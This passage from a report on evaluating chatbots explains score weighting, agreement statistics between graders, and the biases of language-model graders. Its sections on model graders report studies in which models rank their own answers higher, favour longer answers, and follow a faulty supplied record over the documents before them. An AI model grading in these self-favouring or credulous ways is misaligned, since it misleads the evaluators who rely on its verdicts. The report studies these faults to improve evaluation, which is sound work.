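Among the prompts the chatbots answered, the rate of false claims rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase. The share of prompts with a sound answer also rose. NewsGuard explained that the chatbots had been refusing out of caution the year before. The first row is more useful for judging the spread of falsehoods, and the last row for deciding whether to trust an answer.

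### Who should set the weights

Any single score depends on weights, and even a simple average gives each dimension a weight of one third. Sometimes the choice of weights hardly affects which model ranks higher. In the EBU study, Gemini had fewer serious factual errors than ChatGPT but three times the rate of serious sourcing problems. Gemini would score better on a weighted average of these two criteria only if factual errors had more than eight times the weight of sourcing problems.

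In *SourceBench*, a small change in the weights alters the ranking. By simple average, the search tool Gensee came fifth, 0.007 points out of 5 behind GPT-4o in third place. Jin and colleagues then gave each of the three content criteria 1.5 times the weight of the others, and Gensee moved up to third. Any multiplier above about 1.1 would have put it ahead of GPT-4o. One of the researchers is affiliated with GenseeAI, which makes the tool. There are good reasons to care most about a page's content, and the paper prints both averages, but readers would have less reason for doubt if someone without a stake had chosen the weights.

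Setting the weights requires judging which faults do the most harm, so technical skill is not enough. Doctors are well placed to judge how dangerous an outdated dose is, and election officials know what happens to voters who bring the wrong documents. For political questions, the people choosing the weights should come from more than one side, because a panel that considers its own views neutral may see little harm in slanted answers. Ordinary users should also have a say, because the mistakes affect them.

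Whoever sets the weights should do so before seeing any results and explain the reasons. The evaluator can then recalculate the ranking with other plausible weights. If two chatbots change places, calling them tied is more honest than announcing a winner.

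## Measuring agreement between graders

If graders would give the same answer different verdicts, no choice of weights can make up for it. To find out how often that happens, an evaluator can have two people grade the same answers separately and calculate the percentage of verdicts that match. This percentage, called raw agreement, can mislead because some verdicts match by chance.

Raw agreement of 90% between graders is good when passes and fails are equally common, but poor when nearly every answer passes. If 95 of every 100 answers deserved to pass a criterion on loaded language, someone who passed every answer without reading it would match a perfect grader 95% of the time. If only half the answers deserved to pass, that person would match the perfect grader 50% of the time.

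### Three corrections for chance

Many measures of agreement have the same form, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out:

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 if the graders always agree, 0 if they agree as often as would be expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often. The measures differ mainly in how they estimate $p_e$.

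Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is for two graders who grade the same answers. Suppose one grader passes a share $p_1$ of the answers and the other passes $p_2$. If they handed out verdicts at random in those proportions, they would agree with probability

$$p_e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreements instead of matches:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

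$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement that would result from randomly reassigning all the grades. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, explains that alpha emerged in content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories. Alpha allows any number of graders and missing grades, and can take account of the size of a disagreement. On the 0-to-2 scale used for the traffic answers, squaring the differences would make a split between 0 and 2 count four times as much as a split between 1 and 2.

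For two graders and a yes-or-no criterion, alpha is usually close to kappa, but they differ slightly when one grader is stricter. If one grader passes 80 of 100 answers and the other passes 60 of those 80 and no others, kappa is 0.55 and alpha is 0.53. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, calls them mathematically equivalent for such data, which is only approximately true.

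The statistician Kilem Gwet devised AC1 for cases where one verdict is much more common than the other. If $\pi$ is the average share of passes, then

$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi).$$

Gwet's AC1 assumes that graders guess only on hard answers, so few of their matches are due to luck. For a yes-or-no criterion, its estimate of chance agreement never exceeds 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as one verdict becomes more common. Kappa's estimate can reach 1, which Gwet regards as a flaw.

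### Two sets of grades with 90% raw agreement

Suppose two graders check 100 answers for loaded language, and half the answers pass. Call this the even set.

| Even set | Second grader: pass | Second grader: fail |
|---|---|---|
| First grader: pass | 45 | 5 |
| First grader: fail | 5 | 45 |

They then check another 100 answers, and nearly all of them pass. Call this the lopsided set.

| Lopsided set | Second grader: pass | Second grader: fail |
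|---|---|---|
| First grader: pass | 90 | 5 |
| First grader: fail | 5 | 0 |

Raw agreement is 90% in both sets. In the even set, each grader passes half the answers, so both formulas put chance agreement at 0.5:

$$\kappa = \text{AC1} = \frac{0.90 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.80.$$

In the lopsided set, each grader passes 95%. Chance agreement is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$ for kappa but only $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.095$ for AC1:

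$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx -0.05, \qquad \text{AC1} = \frac{0.90 - 0.095}{1 - 0.095} \approx 0.89.$$

Alpha is very close to kappa here, at 0.80 and −0.05.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) call this kind of result a paradox of kappa in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* and point to AC1 as an alternative. But kappa's low value reflects a real problem, since each grader failed five answers in the lopsided set and they never failed the same one.

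AC1 can be high even when graders agree only by chance. Suppose two graders each failed one answer in 100 at random, without reading any of them. They would agree about 98% of the time, and AC1 would also be about 0.98, while kappa would be zero.

Many impartiality criteria are lopsided, since current chatbots rarely praise or attack a party when asked to describe its position. Whether the graders are good enough for such criteria depends on what the evaluator needs. The graders in the lopsided set both give a pass rate of 95%, so they do well at estimating the share of answers that pass, but their grades are useless to a developer who wants a list of slanted answers to fix.

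An evaluator should therefore report how often the graders agree on fails. The F1 measure from the first section does this if one grader's fails are used as the reference for the other's. It is 0.90 in the even set and zero in the lopsided one. It also helps to add answers with deliberate faults, such as one that leaves out the residents' view, until perhaps a third or half of the set fails. But the new figures then apply to that mixture, not to ordinary answers.

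| Situation | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two graders, no missing grades, both verdicts common | Cohen's kappa |
| More graders, missing grades or an ordered scale | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Nearly every answer gets the same verdict | AC1 with kappa or alpha, plus agreement on fails |

*Multi-Label Agreement* cites a warning by the statisticians Vach and Gerke that AC1 can't simply replace kappa, because it assumes a different model of chance. The two can move in opposite directions. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four systems looked for debt covenants in companies' annual reports. When the researchers changed the rule about which documents counted, kappa rose for all six pairs of systems and AC1 fell for all six. The changes were at most 0.016, but reporting only kappa would have wrongly suggested that the systems had become more consistent, and reporting only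 AC1 would have wrongly suggested the opposite.

### Agreement in *Polistemics*

In *Polistemics*, the test of answers about party positions, three small language models graded every answer. On the five impartiality questions, their AC1 was 0.95, but their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.29. Fleiss' kappa is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two graders. It was 0.76 on the faithfulness rubric and 0.89 on the certainty rubric, where yes and no were both common.

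About 97% of the impartiality verdicts were passes, and all three graders agreed 93% of the time. These figures imply that when one grader failed an answer on a question, another grader also failed it only about 31% of the time. The graders were therefore much more likely to agree on a pass than on a failure.

The question about softened language had an AC1 of 0.79, while the other four scored from 0.97 to 0.99. Answers almost never failed those four, so their AC1 would have been high even if the fails had been random, and the gap doesn't prove that they are clearer questions. Softening is a matter of degree, however, and the graders clearly drew the line in different places. The most lenient grader passed 91% of answers on the softening question and the strictest passed 83%, which is another reason not to rely much on the overall rate of softening.

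Peters and colleagues also ran each grader three times on 11,397 answers to measure how often its impartiality verdicts changed. Gemini was the most consistent, with runs that differed on 1.3% of its verdicts, compared with 6.3% for DeepSeek and 9.2% for MiMo. For the softening question, the figure was 18.2%. A grader whose verdicts often change between runs can't closely match other graders, so some of the disagreement about softening was noise. Using each grader's most common verdict from the three runs, instead of its verdict from a single run, changed the panel's result for 4.4% of the answers.

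### Agreement in other evaluations

*Whose Facts Count?*, a cultural audit of SimpleQA, shows how much agreement can vary between the criteria of a single rubric. Two people graded the same 52 questions on all six criteria.

| Criterion | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Assumes a single true answer | 0.94 |
| Excludes oral or community knowledge | 0.76 |
| Relies on English-language sources | 0.57 |
| Depends on a Western point of reference | 0.44 |
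| Uses individualist framing | −0.24 |
| Leaves out the Global South or frames it colonially | −0.40 |

An alpha of −0.05 can occur when most answers in a set get the same mark, but −0.40 is much harder to explain that way. If the two human graders used only two of the three possible marks on the last criterion, as the automated scoring of the full set did, they must have disagreed on more than half of the questions. They may have read the scale in opposite directions.

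The figure for English-language sources is also odd. In the audit, all 4,326 questions received the same mark on this criterion, but alpha is undefined unless marks vary. At least one of the two people must therefore have given a question a different mark.

Zahra and colleagues calculated these figures after the two graders had discussed their disputed marks, so even the good figures don't show how well graders agree when they work separately. Evaluators should calculate agreement from the first, independent verdicts, before the graders discuss them.

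HealthBench, the medical test OpenAI released in 2025, offers a comparison outside politics and culture. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether answers met particular criteria. Most cases had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them all. Since 77% of all verdicts were passes, the formulas above give a kappa of about 0.38 and an AC1 of about 0.66.

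OpenAI's own figures show 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, probably because its measure weights passes and fails equally. Agreement between the physicians and its model grader fell in the same range. Even trained specialists with written criteria can therefore disagree a good deal, so low agreement on impartiality doesn't necessarily indicate political prejudice.

The EBU and BBC study gives no agreement coefficient. Besides the quality checks, its methodology describes written and video briefings for the journalists, with examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues. The briefings probably made the journalists more consistent, but nobody can tell by how much. The EBU lists four broadcasters that tested the assistants in English: the BBC, CBC, NPR and Deutsche Welle. In a future round, each could grade some of the others' answers without translation.

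No statistic can make up for the lack of a second grader. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that when one model grades everything with one set of instructions, its errors can't be told apart from real differences between answers. The same is true when one person does all the grading.

### What counts as good agreement

Many researchers treat 0.80 as good agreement and 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions, a convention associated with Krippendorff's work. Another common scale, by Landis and Koch, labels values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their cut-offs were arbitrary. Both conventions use the same cut-offs regardless of what the grades are for.

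A given kappa threshold is harder to reach when nearly all answers pass. If half the answers pass, graders who disagree on one answer in ten have a kappa of 0.80, and graders who disagree on one in six have a kappa of 0.67. If 95% of answers pass, graders must disagree on fewer than one answer in fifty to reach 0.80.

The labels also depend on the measure. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale) and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). In the lopsided set above, kappa would be "poor" and AC1 "almost perfect". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the labels for kappa don't suit AC1.

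The threshold for agreement should depend on the harm a wrong grade could do. If grades only decide which answers an editor reads first, a kappa of 0.60 may be fine, because the editor will catch the false alarms. A government that rejects a supplier over an impartiality score should require a much higher kappa.

### How many answers to grade twice

A coefficient from a small sample can be far from the true value. Evaluators can estimate the uncertainty by resampling, or bootstrapping. A program draws 100 answers at random from a set of 100 double-graded answers, putting each one back before the next draw, so some answers appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates kappa for that sample and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which measures how well two models agreed when labelling research papers,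 uses 2,000 resamples and reports kappa and AC1.

If several chatbots answered each question, the program should draw whole questions, with all their answers, instead of single answers. One confusing question may cause graders to disagree about every chatbot's answer, and treating those disagreements as unrelated would make the interval too narrow.

For the even set, the interval for kappa runs from just under 0.7 to just over 0.9, so 100 answers are too few to show whether these graders meet the 0.80 threshold. For the lopsided set, resampling gives an interval of about −0.09 to −0.01. This is too narrow, because the set contains no answer that both graders failed, and so no resample can contain one. With none in 100, the true rate of such answers could still be as high as 3%. If it were 3% and the graders still agreed on 90% of answers, kappa would be about 0.32.

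The standard formula for kappa's uncertainty shows how many double-graded answers an evaluator needs for a margin of ±0.10.

| True kappa | If 50% of answers pass | If 95% of answers pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | About 140 | About 770 |
| 0.60 | About 250 | About 1,350 |

A reasonable target is therefore 150 to 250 double-graded answers per criterion, with plenty of both passes and fails. Adding faulty answers on purpose to get enough fails takes much less work than grading a thousand ordinary answers. The SimpleQA audit's sample had only 52 questions. With that many answers, the margin of error would be about ±0.16 for a kappa of 0.80 and ±0.22 for a kappa of 0.60, even if half of the answers passed.

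A smaller sample can be enough to rule out mediocre agreement, but not to measure agreement precisely. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of medical scans, includes a calculation that 59 cases were needed to test agreement against a kappa of 0.50 with 90% power.

### Separating the causes of variation

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, divides the variation in scores into parts with different causes. For answers that several people grade, the simplest version is

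$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_g + \sigma^2_{ag}.$$

The first part, $\sigma^2_a$, is the real difference between answers. The second, $\sigma^2_g$, comes from some graders being stricter than others. The third, $\sigma^2_{ag}$, covers disagreements about particular answers, along with random error. If an evaluator averages the scores of $n$ graders, the reliability of the resulting ranking is

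$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_a}{\sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_{ag}/n}.$$

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example with simulated scores for emails by people learning English. The variance is 0.871 between emails, 0.145 from grader strictness and 0.391 from everything else, so $G$ is 0.69 with one human grader and 0.87 with three. These figures leave out strictness because it doesn't affect a ranking if the same graders score everything. It can affect whether an email reaches a pass mark, so for that use $\sigma^2_g/n$ belongs in the denominator too, and the figures fall to 0.62 and 0.83.

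For model graders, Kishore also varies the wording of the instructions and the number of runs.

| Scores averaged for each answer | Number of scores | $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one wording, one run | 1 | 0.74 |
| One model, one wording, five runs | 5 | 0.78 |
| One model, four wordings, one run | 4 | 0.84 |
| Two models, two wordings, one run | 4 | 0.88 |

Repeated runs of the same model with the same wording had an alpha of at least 0.91, but different models disagreed about which emails were better. A researcher who checked only repeated runs would have missed this disagreement and considered any one of these graders highly reliable. The data are artificial, so the figures illustrate the method and don't measure how reliable real graders are.

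To compare chatbots, an evaluator also has to consider the questions. Chatbots do better on some questions than others, and a grader may prefer one chatbot's style. Leaving aside some smaller terms, the error in comparing chatbots is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{cq}}{n_q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{cg}}{n_g},$$

where $\sigma^2_{cq}$ is the variation in how chatbots do on different questions, $\sigma^2_{cg}$ is the variation in how different graders treat each chatbot, and $n_q$ and $n_g$ are the numbers of questions and graders. Suppose the two variances are 0.40 and 0.02. With 100 questions and one grader, the error is 0.024. Ten times as many questions reduce it only to 0.0204, while three more graders reduce it to 0.009. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about tests with model graders, where running more questions is the usual response to noisy scores.

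Borgohain and Mariathas used this approach on the HealthBench verdicts. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or was random. Replacing the strictest and most lenient physicians would therefore do little to reduce disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

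No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, so the data don't show how often physicians would have disagreed with themselves. They could have done so often. In a study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Bad wording or real disagreement

Low agreement on an impartiality criterion can mean that the wording is vague and graders interpret it differently, in which case the criterion needs rewriting. It can also mean that graders interpret it the same way but disagree about what is fair. That disagreement shows how people see the answer, and an evaluator who kept rewriting the criterion until everyone agreed would lose that information.

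The best way to start understanding why graders disagree is to look at their reasons. If each grader marks the words that decided the verdict, the evaluator may find that one was counting viewpoints while another was judging tone. Some disagreements then disappear. Annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, reviewed and classified their differences. At first they had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside differences where both answers were right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining differences were subjective. Two graders judging impartiality could also both be right if one objects to a missing viewpoint and the other to the verb "claims".

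The next step is to rewrite the criterion and test it on new answers. If agreement rises, the wording was probably at fault. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which researchers used about 50 pilot examples to find gaps in the instructions before five people labelled each item. The researchers argue that the remaining disagreements were real because all five people chose different labels only about 1% of the time. This is weak evidence because five people choosing at random from five labels would all differ less than 4% of the time, and with fewer labels they could not all differ.

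Graders may also disagree because they lack information. On HealthBench prompts with missing context or ambiguous phrasing, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases. On prompts where medical knowledge was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty. Missing context explained only a small part of the disagreement overall, but it is easy to fix. For the traffic scheme, every grader should have the August count and the list of viewpoints before starting.

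If graders still disagree, the evaluator can check whether their verdicts depend on which side they support. Suppose 20 people judge whether an answer about the traffic scheme is fair, and 12 say yes. The same total could come from either of these patterns:

| | Supporters who say it is fair | Opponents who say it is fair |
|---|---|---|
| No difference between sides | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Large difference between sides | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

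If the sides don't differ, the cause may be vague wording, carelessness or a disagreement unrelated to the scheme. If they differ as much as in the last row, opponents probably see something missing that supporters overlook. Having the same people regrade the answer a few weeks later would help confirm this, since a real opinion should be more stable than a guess.

A majority vote would record a pass in both cases. The evaluator should instead publish the result for each side, as Stray's definition of neutrality also requires. This applies only to judgements of fairness. If graders disagree about whether the August count showed a fall of 4% or 14%, the evaluator should look up the count.

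## Language models as graders

Checking a single answer could take the EBU's journalists several hours. A language model can grade thousands in a night, so most large evaluations now use one as the grader. The reliability of its grades depends on the information it receives, whose answers it is grading and when its training ended.

### What the grader receives and returns

A model grader knows nothing about a case except what it learned in training and what is in its prompt. For an answer about the traffic scheme, a full prompt would contain:

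- the question and the date on which somebody asked it
- the chatbot's answer
- a dated reference answer, such as "down 4% in the August count, down 12% in March"
- evidence, such as the council's report and the list of viewpoints
- the criterion, the permitted verdicts and the rules for choosing between them

The grader might answer "fail" to the question "Is the main figure the latest one available?", quote the words it based this on ("Traffic is down 12%") and give a one-line reason. It usually writes this in a fixed format that a program can read.

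What graders are asked to return varies a lot. In the experiment in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), graders mostly saw a question, an answer and a five-point scale, and returned one number. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a test on Bangladesh's changing customs rules, has its graders answer fixed yes-or-no questions and forbids them to give a score. A program does the arithmetic. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests how models treat countries in conflict, requires its grader to support each score with quotations from both answers and to name the country that any inconsistency favours. Quotations are useful because a person can check them quickly.

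A panel sends the same prompt to several models. For yes-or-no verdicts the majority wins, and for numerical scores the evaluator usually takes the average. Suppose each of three graders is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is then right with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

If all three make the same mistakes, the panel stays at 80%. Language models learn from much of the same text, so real panels probably fall in between.

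*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that panels of six graders were no more reliable than panels of two on 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. But the six graders were two models, each run at three settings for how long to reason, so the added graders were close to copies. The result is weak evidence about whether adding models from other companies would improve reliability.

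### How much a reference answer helps

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) measured how grading changes when graders don't have the reference answer. The study used 755 questions about solar cells, with correct answers that a program had computed from 45,441 device records. Six systems answered every question, and 20.4% of the 4,530 answers were right. The table shows how two graders did.

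| Grader | What it received | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference answer | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| | Retrieved passages | 0.58 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| | Question and answer only | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference answer | 0.67 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| | Retrieved passages | 0.23 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| | Question and answer only | 0.09 | 45.7% | 41.1% |

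When Claude graded answers using passages instead of a reference answer, it estimated overall accuracy at 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure. But it rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted a similar number of wrong ones. An evaluator who checked only the total would have thought Claude was an excellent grader. Without a reference answer, Qwen gave the top rank to a system that answered from memory and was right 4.2% of the time.

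The gap may be smaller for news questions. Many of the solar-cell questions ask for a count or a median across many papers, which eight passages can't contain, whereas one council report can show how far traffic has fallen. Still, Guerra and colleagues found the same pattern on ordinary test questions. Their graders rated known correct answers 1.59 points higher than known wrong ones on the five-point scale, and 3.30 points higher when they could see the right answer.

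Reference answers can themselves be incomplete or wrong. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders with only reference answers wrongly rejected 66 of 624 answers and wrongly accepted 5, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch should be checked. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) found two faulty reference answers among the cases where its grader and a human disagreed.

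### Favouring its own answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. The measure of favouritism is

$$\text{average rank from the other seven models} - \text{rank from the answer's own model}.$$

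If the other models rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is 2 places. Both rankings are of the same answer, so a model doesn't appear more biased just because it writes better answers. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places.

Removing the rubric didn't eliminate models' preference for their own answers. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the preference slightly, by 0.09 places, so name recognition isn't the cause. A simpler explanation is that a model's answers and grades reflect the same assumptions about what is true and important. That would make factuality scores less reliable, because a grader that shares a chatbot's false assumption will mark the resulting error as correct.

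Strict criteria don't prevent graders from favoring their own answers either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains commas. They measured how often each grader wrongly passed an answer on a criterion it had failed. On a test of following instructions, 11 of the 12 graders made this mistake more often with their own answers than with those of unrelated models, although the difference was clear for only two. On a programming test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code. The ratio overstates the problem, because GPT-5 got 97% of the programming verdicts right and so rarely made this mistake with anyone else's code.

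On the medical test HealthBench, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more than a panel did, but Llama 4 Maverick graded itself more harshly than it graded other models. On the instruction test, a majority vote of graders from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

The obvious precaution is to use graders that are not among the models being tested. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, used Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither of which took the exam. The two graders agreed on 2,572 of 2,634 answers. Grok was stricter in 56 of the 62 disagreements, so graders that are not being tested can still differ in strictness.

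An evaluator who tests every big company's chatbot may have no strong grader left that is unrelated to any of them. The evaluator can ignore each grader's verdicts on its own model family, but then the chatbots will have different panels of graders, and a chatbot could lose marks because its panel is stricter.

### Length, order and preferences that go in circles

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) asked three models to choose the better of two long answers to questions that need an explanation. It asked three times per pair and took the majority choice. The models matched the human preference in 68% to 69% of cases. A simple statistical formula based on nine rubric scores, such as completeness and coherence, did just as well.

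Some of the preferences were circular. A model preferred answer A to B and B to C, but C to A, so its choices gave no ranking of the three. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. The study could test only sets of three answers in which the model preferred A to B and B to C, so random choices between A and C would have been circular half the time.

When the models disagreed with people, they also tended to pick the longer answer. GPT-4o picked the longer one 248 times and the shorter one 171 times. Gemini's split was 248 to 184, and Llama's was closer to even, at 232 to 199. Much of the human data comes from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a short, witty reply can beat a thorough one, so some of these disagreements may not be errors by the models.

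Swapping the order of the two answers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points for Gemini and Llama and raised it by half a point for GPT-4o. These figures could understate the effect of order, because accuracy stays the same if a swap turns ten right choices into wrong ones and ten wrong choices into right ones. A common safeguard, which Pombal and colleagues used, is to run each comparison in both orders and call it a tie if the winner changes.

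Telling the grader not to favour long answers is an unreliable fix. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, the grader's agreement with humans fell from 92% to 89% after such an instruction, apparently because it shifted the grader's focus from the facts to length. The validation set seems to have had only 93 answers, so the drop amounts to about three of them, but the instruction did not improve agreement.

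Grading each answer alone, one criterion at a time, avoids most of these problems. The order of the answers can't affect the grades, and numerical scores can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Pombal and colleagues also found much less self-preference with separate criteria than with head-to-head comparisons. But an answer can still get a higher grade for being long if the criterion is vague, like "helpful".

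### Other answers in view

Even a grader that scores one answer at a time may see others, for example when the evaluator puts four chatbots' replies in one prompt to save money. Guerra and colleagues tested how this affects ratings. A model answered a question, read responses from six named people, and answered again. The six responses were all correct, all wrong, or half correct and half wrong. Graders then rated the second answer twice, once on its own and once with the six responses visible. Since the answer was identical, any consistent difference between the ratings had to come from the grader.

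On one set of 500 questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B rated answers higher when the other responses it was shown were correct and lower when they were wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen 2.5 7B's ratings barely changed. The opposite pattern might arise because an answer looks better next to six bad ones, but this is a guess, since the analysis doesn't track whether the rated answer agreed with the others.

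Averaging such graders' scores could hide the effect while leaving every grade inaccurate. The four smaller models also agreed poorly when they graded each response alone, with an alpha of 0.235. They are small and fairly old, and stronger graders may be more consistent. But a chatbot's score shouldn't depend on which other chatbots' answers are in the same prompt, and grading answers separately prevents that with little downside.

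### A grader that missed the news

Suppose a grader's training data ends in January 2025. In June 2025, a tester asks two chatbots who the Pope is. One searches the web and answers Leo XIV, while the other relies on memory and answers Francis. Because the grader's training data predates Leo XIV's election, it marks the correct answer as invented and the outdated one as right. Adding the date to the prompt shows that five months have passed, but the grader still has no information about Francis's death.

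This fault is worse than random error because it always penalizes the chatbot with more current information. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) comes closest to measuring it, by testing whether models can tell genuine references to scientific papers from made-up ones. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real papers from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. Eight of the models wrongly flagged between 60% and 89% of the newer papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose training ended later, wrongly flagged 12% and 7%.

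The two Claude models may have learned to treat their knowledge of recent events as unreliable, or they may have seen those papers in training. If they saw the papers in training, their advantage will disappear as newer papers are published. Reminding models of their cutoff date reduced the false alarms, but mostly because the models declined to judge.

**A dated reference answer** is the most direct remedy. If the prompt says "Leo XIV, since 8 May 2025", the grader only has to compare names. But the grader may still rely on its memory instead of the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 graders by replacing the reference with a wrong answer and telling them to grade against it. On FreshQA questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97% to 64% when the replacement came from an unrelated question, and from 98% to 90% when it was plausible. A firmer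 instruction recovered only about a third of the larger loss, and asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly increased that loss. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 points.

This risk looks small with a recent grader, because a real update is more believable than these replacements and the graders resisted least on fast-changing facts, where dated references matter most. Supplying the old answer as well as the new one is better still. The grader in *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) was given both and sorted answers into timely, superseded and unclear. It matched the final human labels on 185 of 200 answers, while the two people who labelled them had at first agreed on only 76%. In *BlindToChange* (2026), another test about facts that had changed, the grader and a human gave the same label to 794 of 800 answers.

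Somebody still has to keep the references up to date, and they cover only the facts their author thought of. If the chatbot adds that Leo XIV was born in Chicago and the reference doesn't mention it, the grader has to rely on memory again.

**Supplied evidence** covers more of the answer, but a grader can trust it too much. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had graders check answers that cited internet standards, some of which a newer standard had replaced. The graders always saw the dates and summaries of both documents, and in some runs they also saw a line from an official-looking record of replacements. When the record was right, graders caught nearly all the outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half the entries, so the record listed 24 replaced standards as still in force.

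| Grader | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the faulty record added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Gemini could identify the standard as out of date from the documents still in the prompt, but it followed the record instead. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the correct detections for every grader except Gemma, but it also restored false alarms about standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced. An evaluator who supplies a list of current office-holders faces the same problem if the list is a month out of date, and would do well to include the underlying news reports and label the list as possibly incomplete.

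**A grader that searches** doesn't need anyone to prepare the evidence. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, only graders with retrieved facts corrected the rankings that exact matching had got backwards on recent questions. But a grader may conclude that a claim is false because it found nothing. When Kim and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 use a lookup tool, its false alarms rose from 13% to 43%. It tended to flag a paper as soon as one database had no record of it, and databases are slow to add recent papers. Kim and colleagues suggest flagging only papers missing from several sources and sending the rest to a person. Even several sources may have nothing yet on a story that broke an hour ago, in which case the grader should answer "cannot assess".

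### Does the grader's own politics matter?

If most language models lean left, as the reader surveys described earlier suggest, a model grader might rate a left-leaning answer as neutral. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four models rate the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians. Each pair had one article from Wikipedia and one from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's Grok wrote. The table shows the percentage of articles each model rated neutral.

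| Grader | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | 15% |
| Grok 4 | 70% | 66% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 87% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90% | 84% |

These scores mean very little on their own, because Wikipedia was rated neutral anywhere from a third of the time to nine times in ten, depending on the grader. But all four graders scored Wikipedia higher, including Grok, which was judging its own work. Grok's scores showed the smallest gap, which could come from political lean, a preference for its own writing, or leniency.

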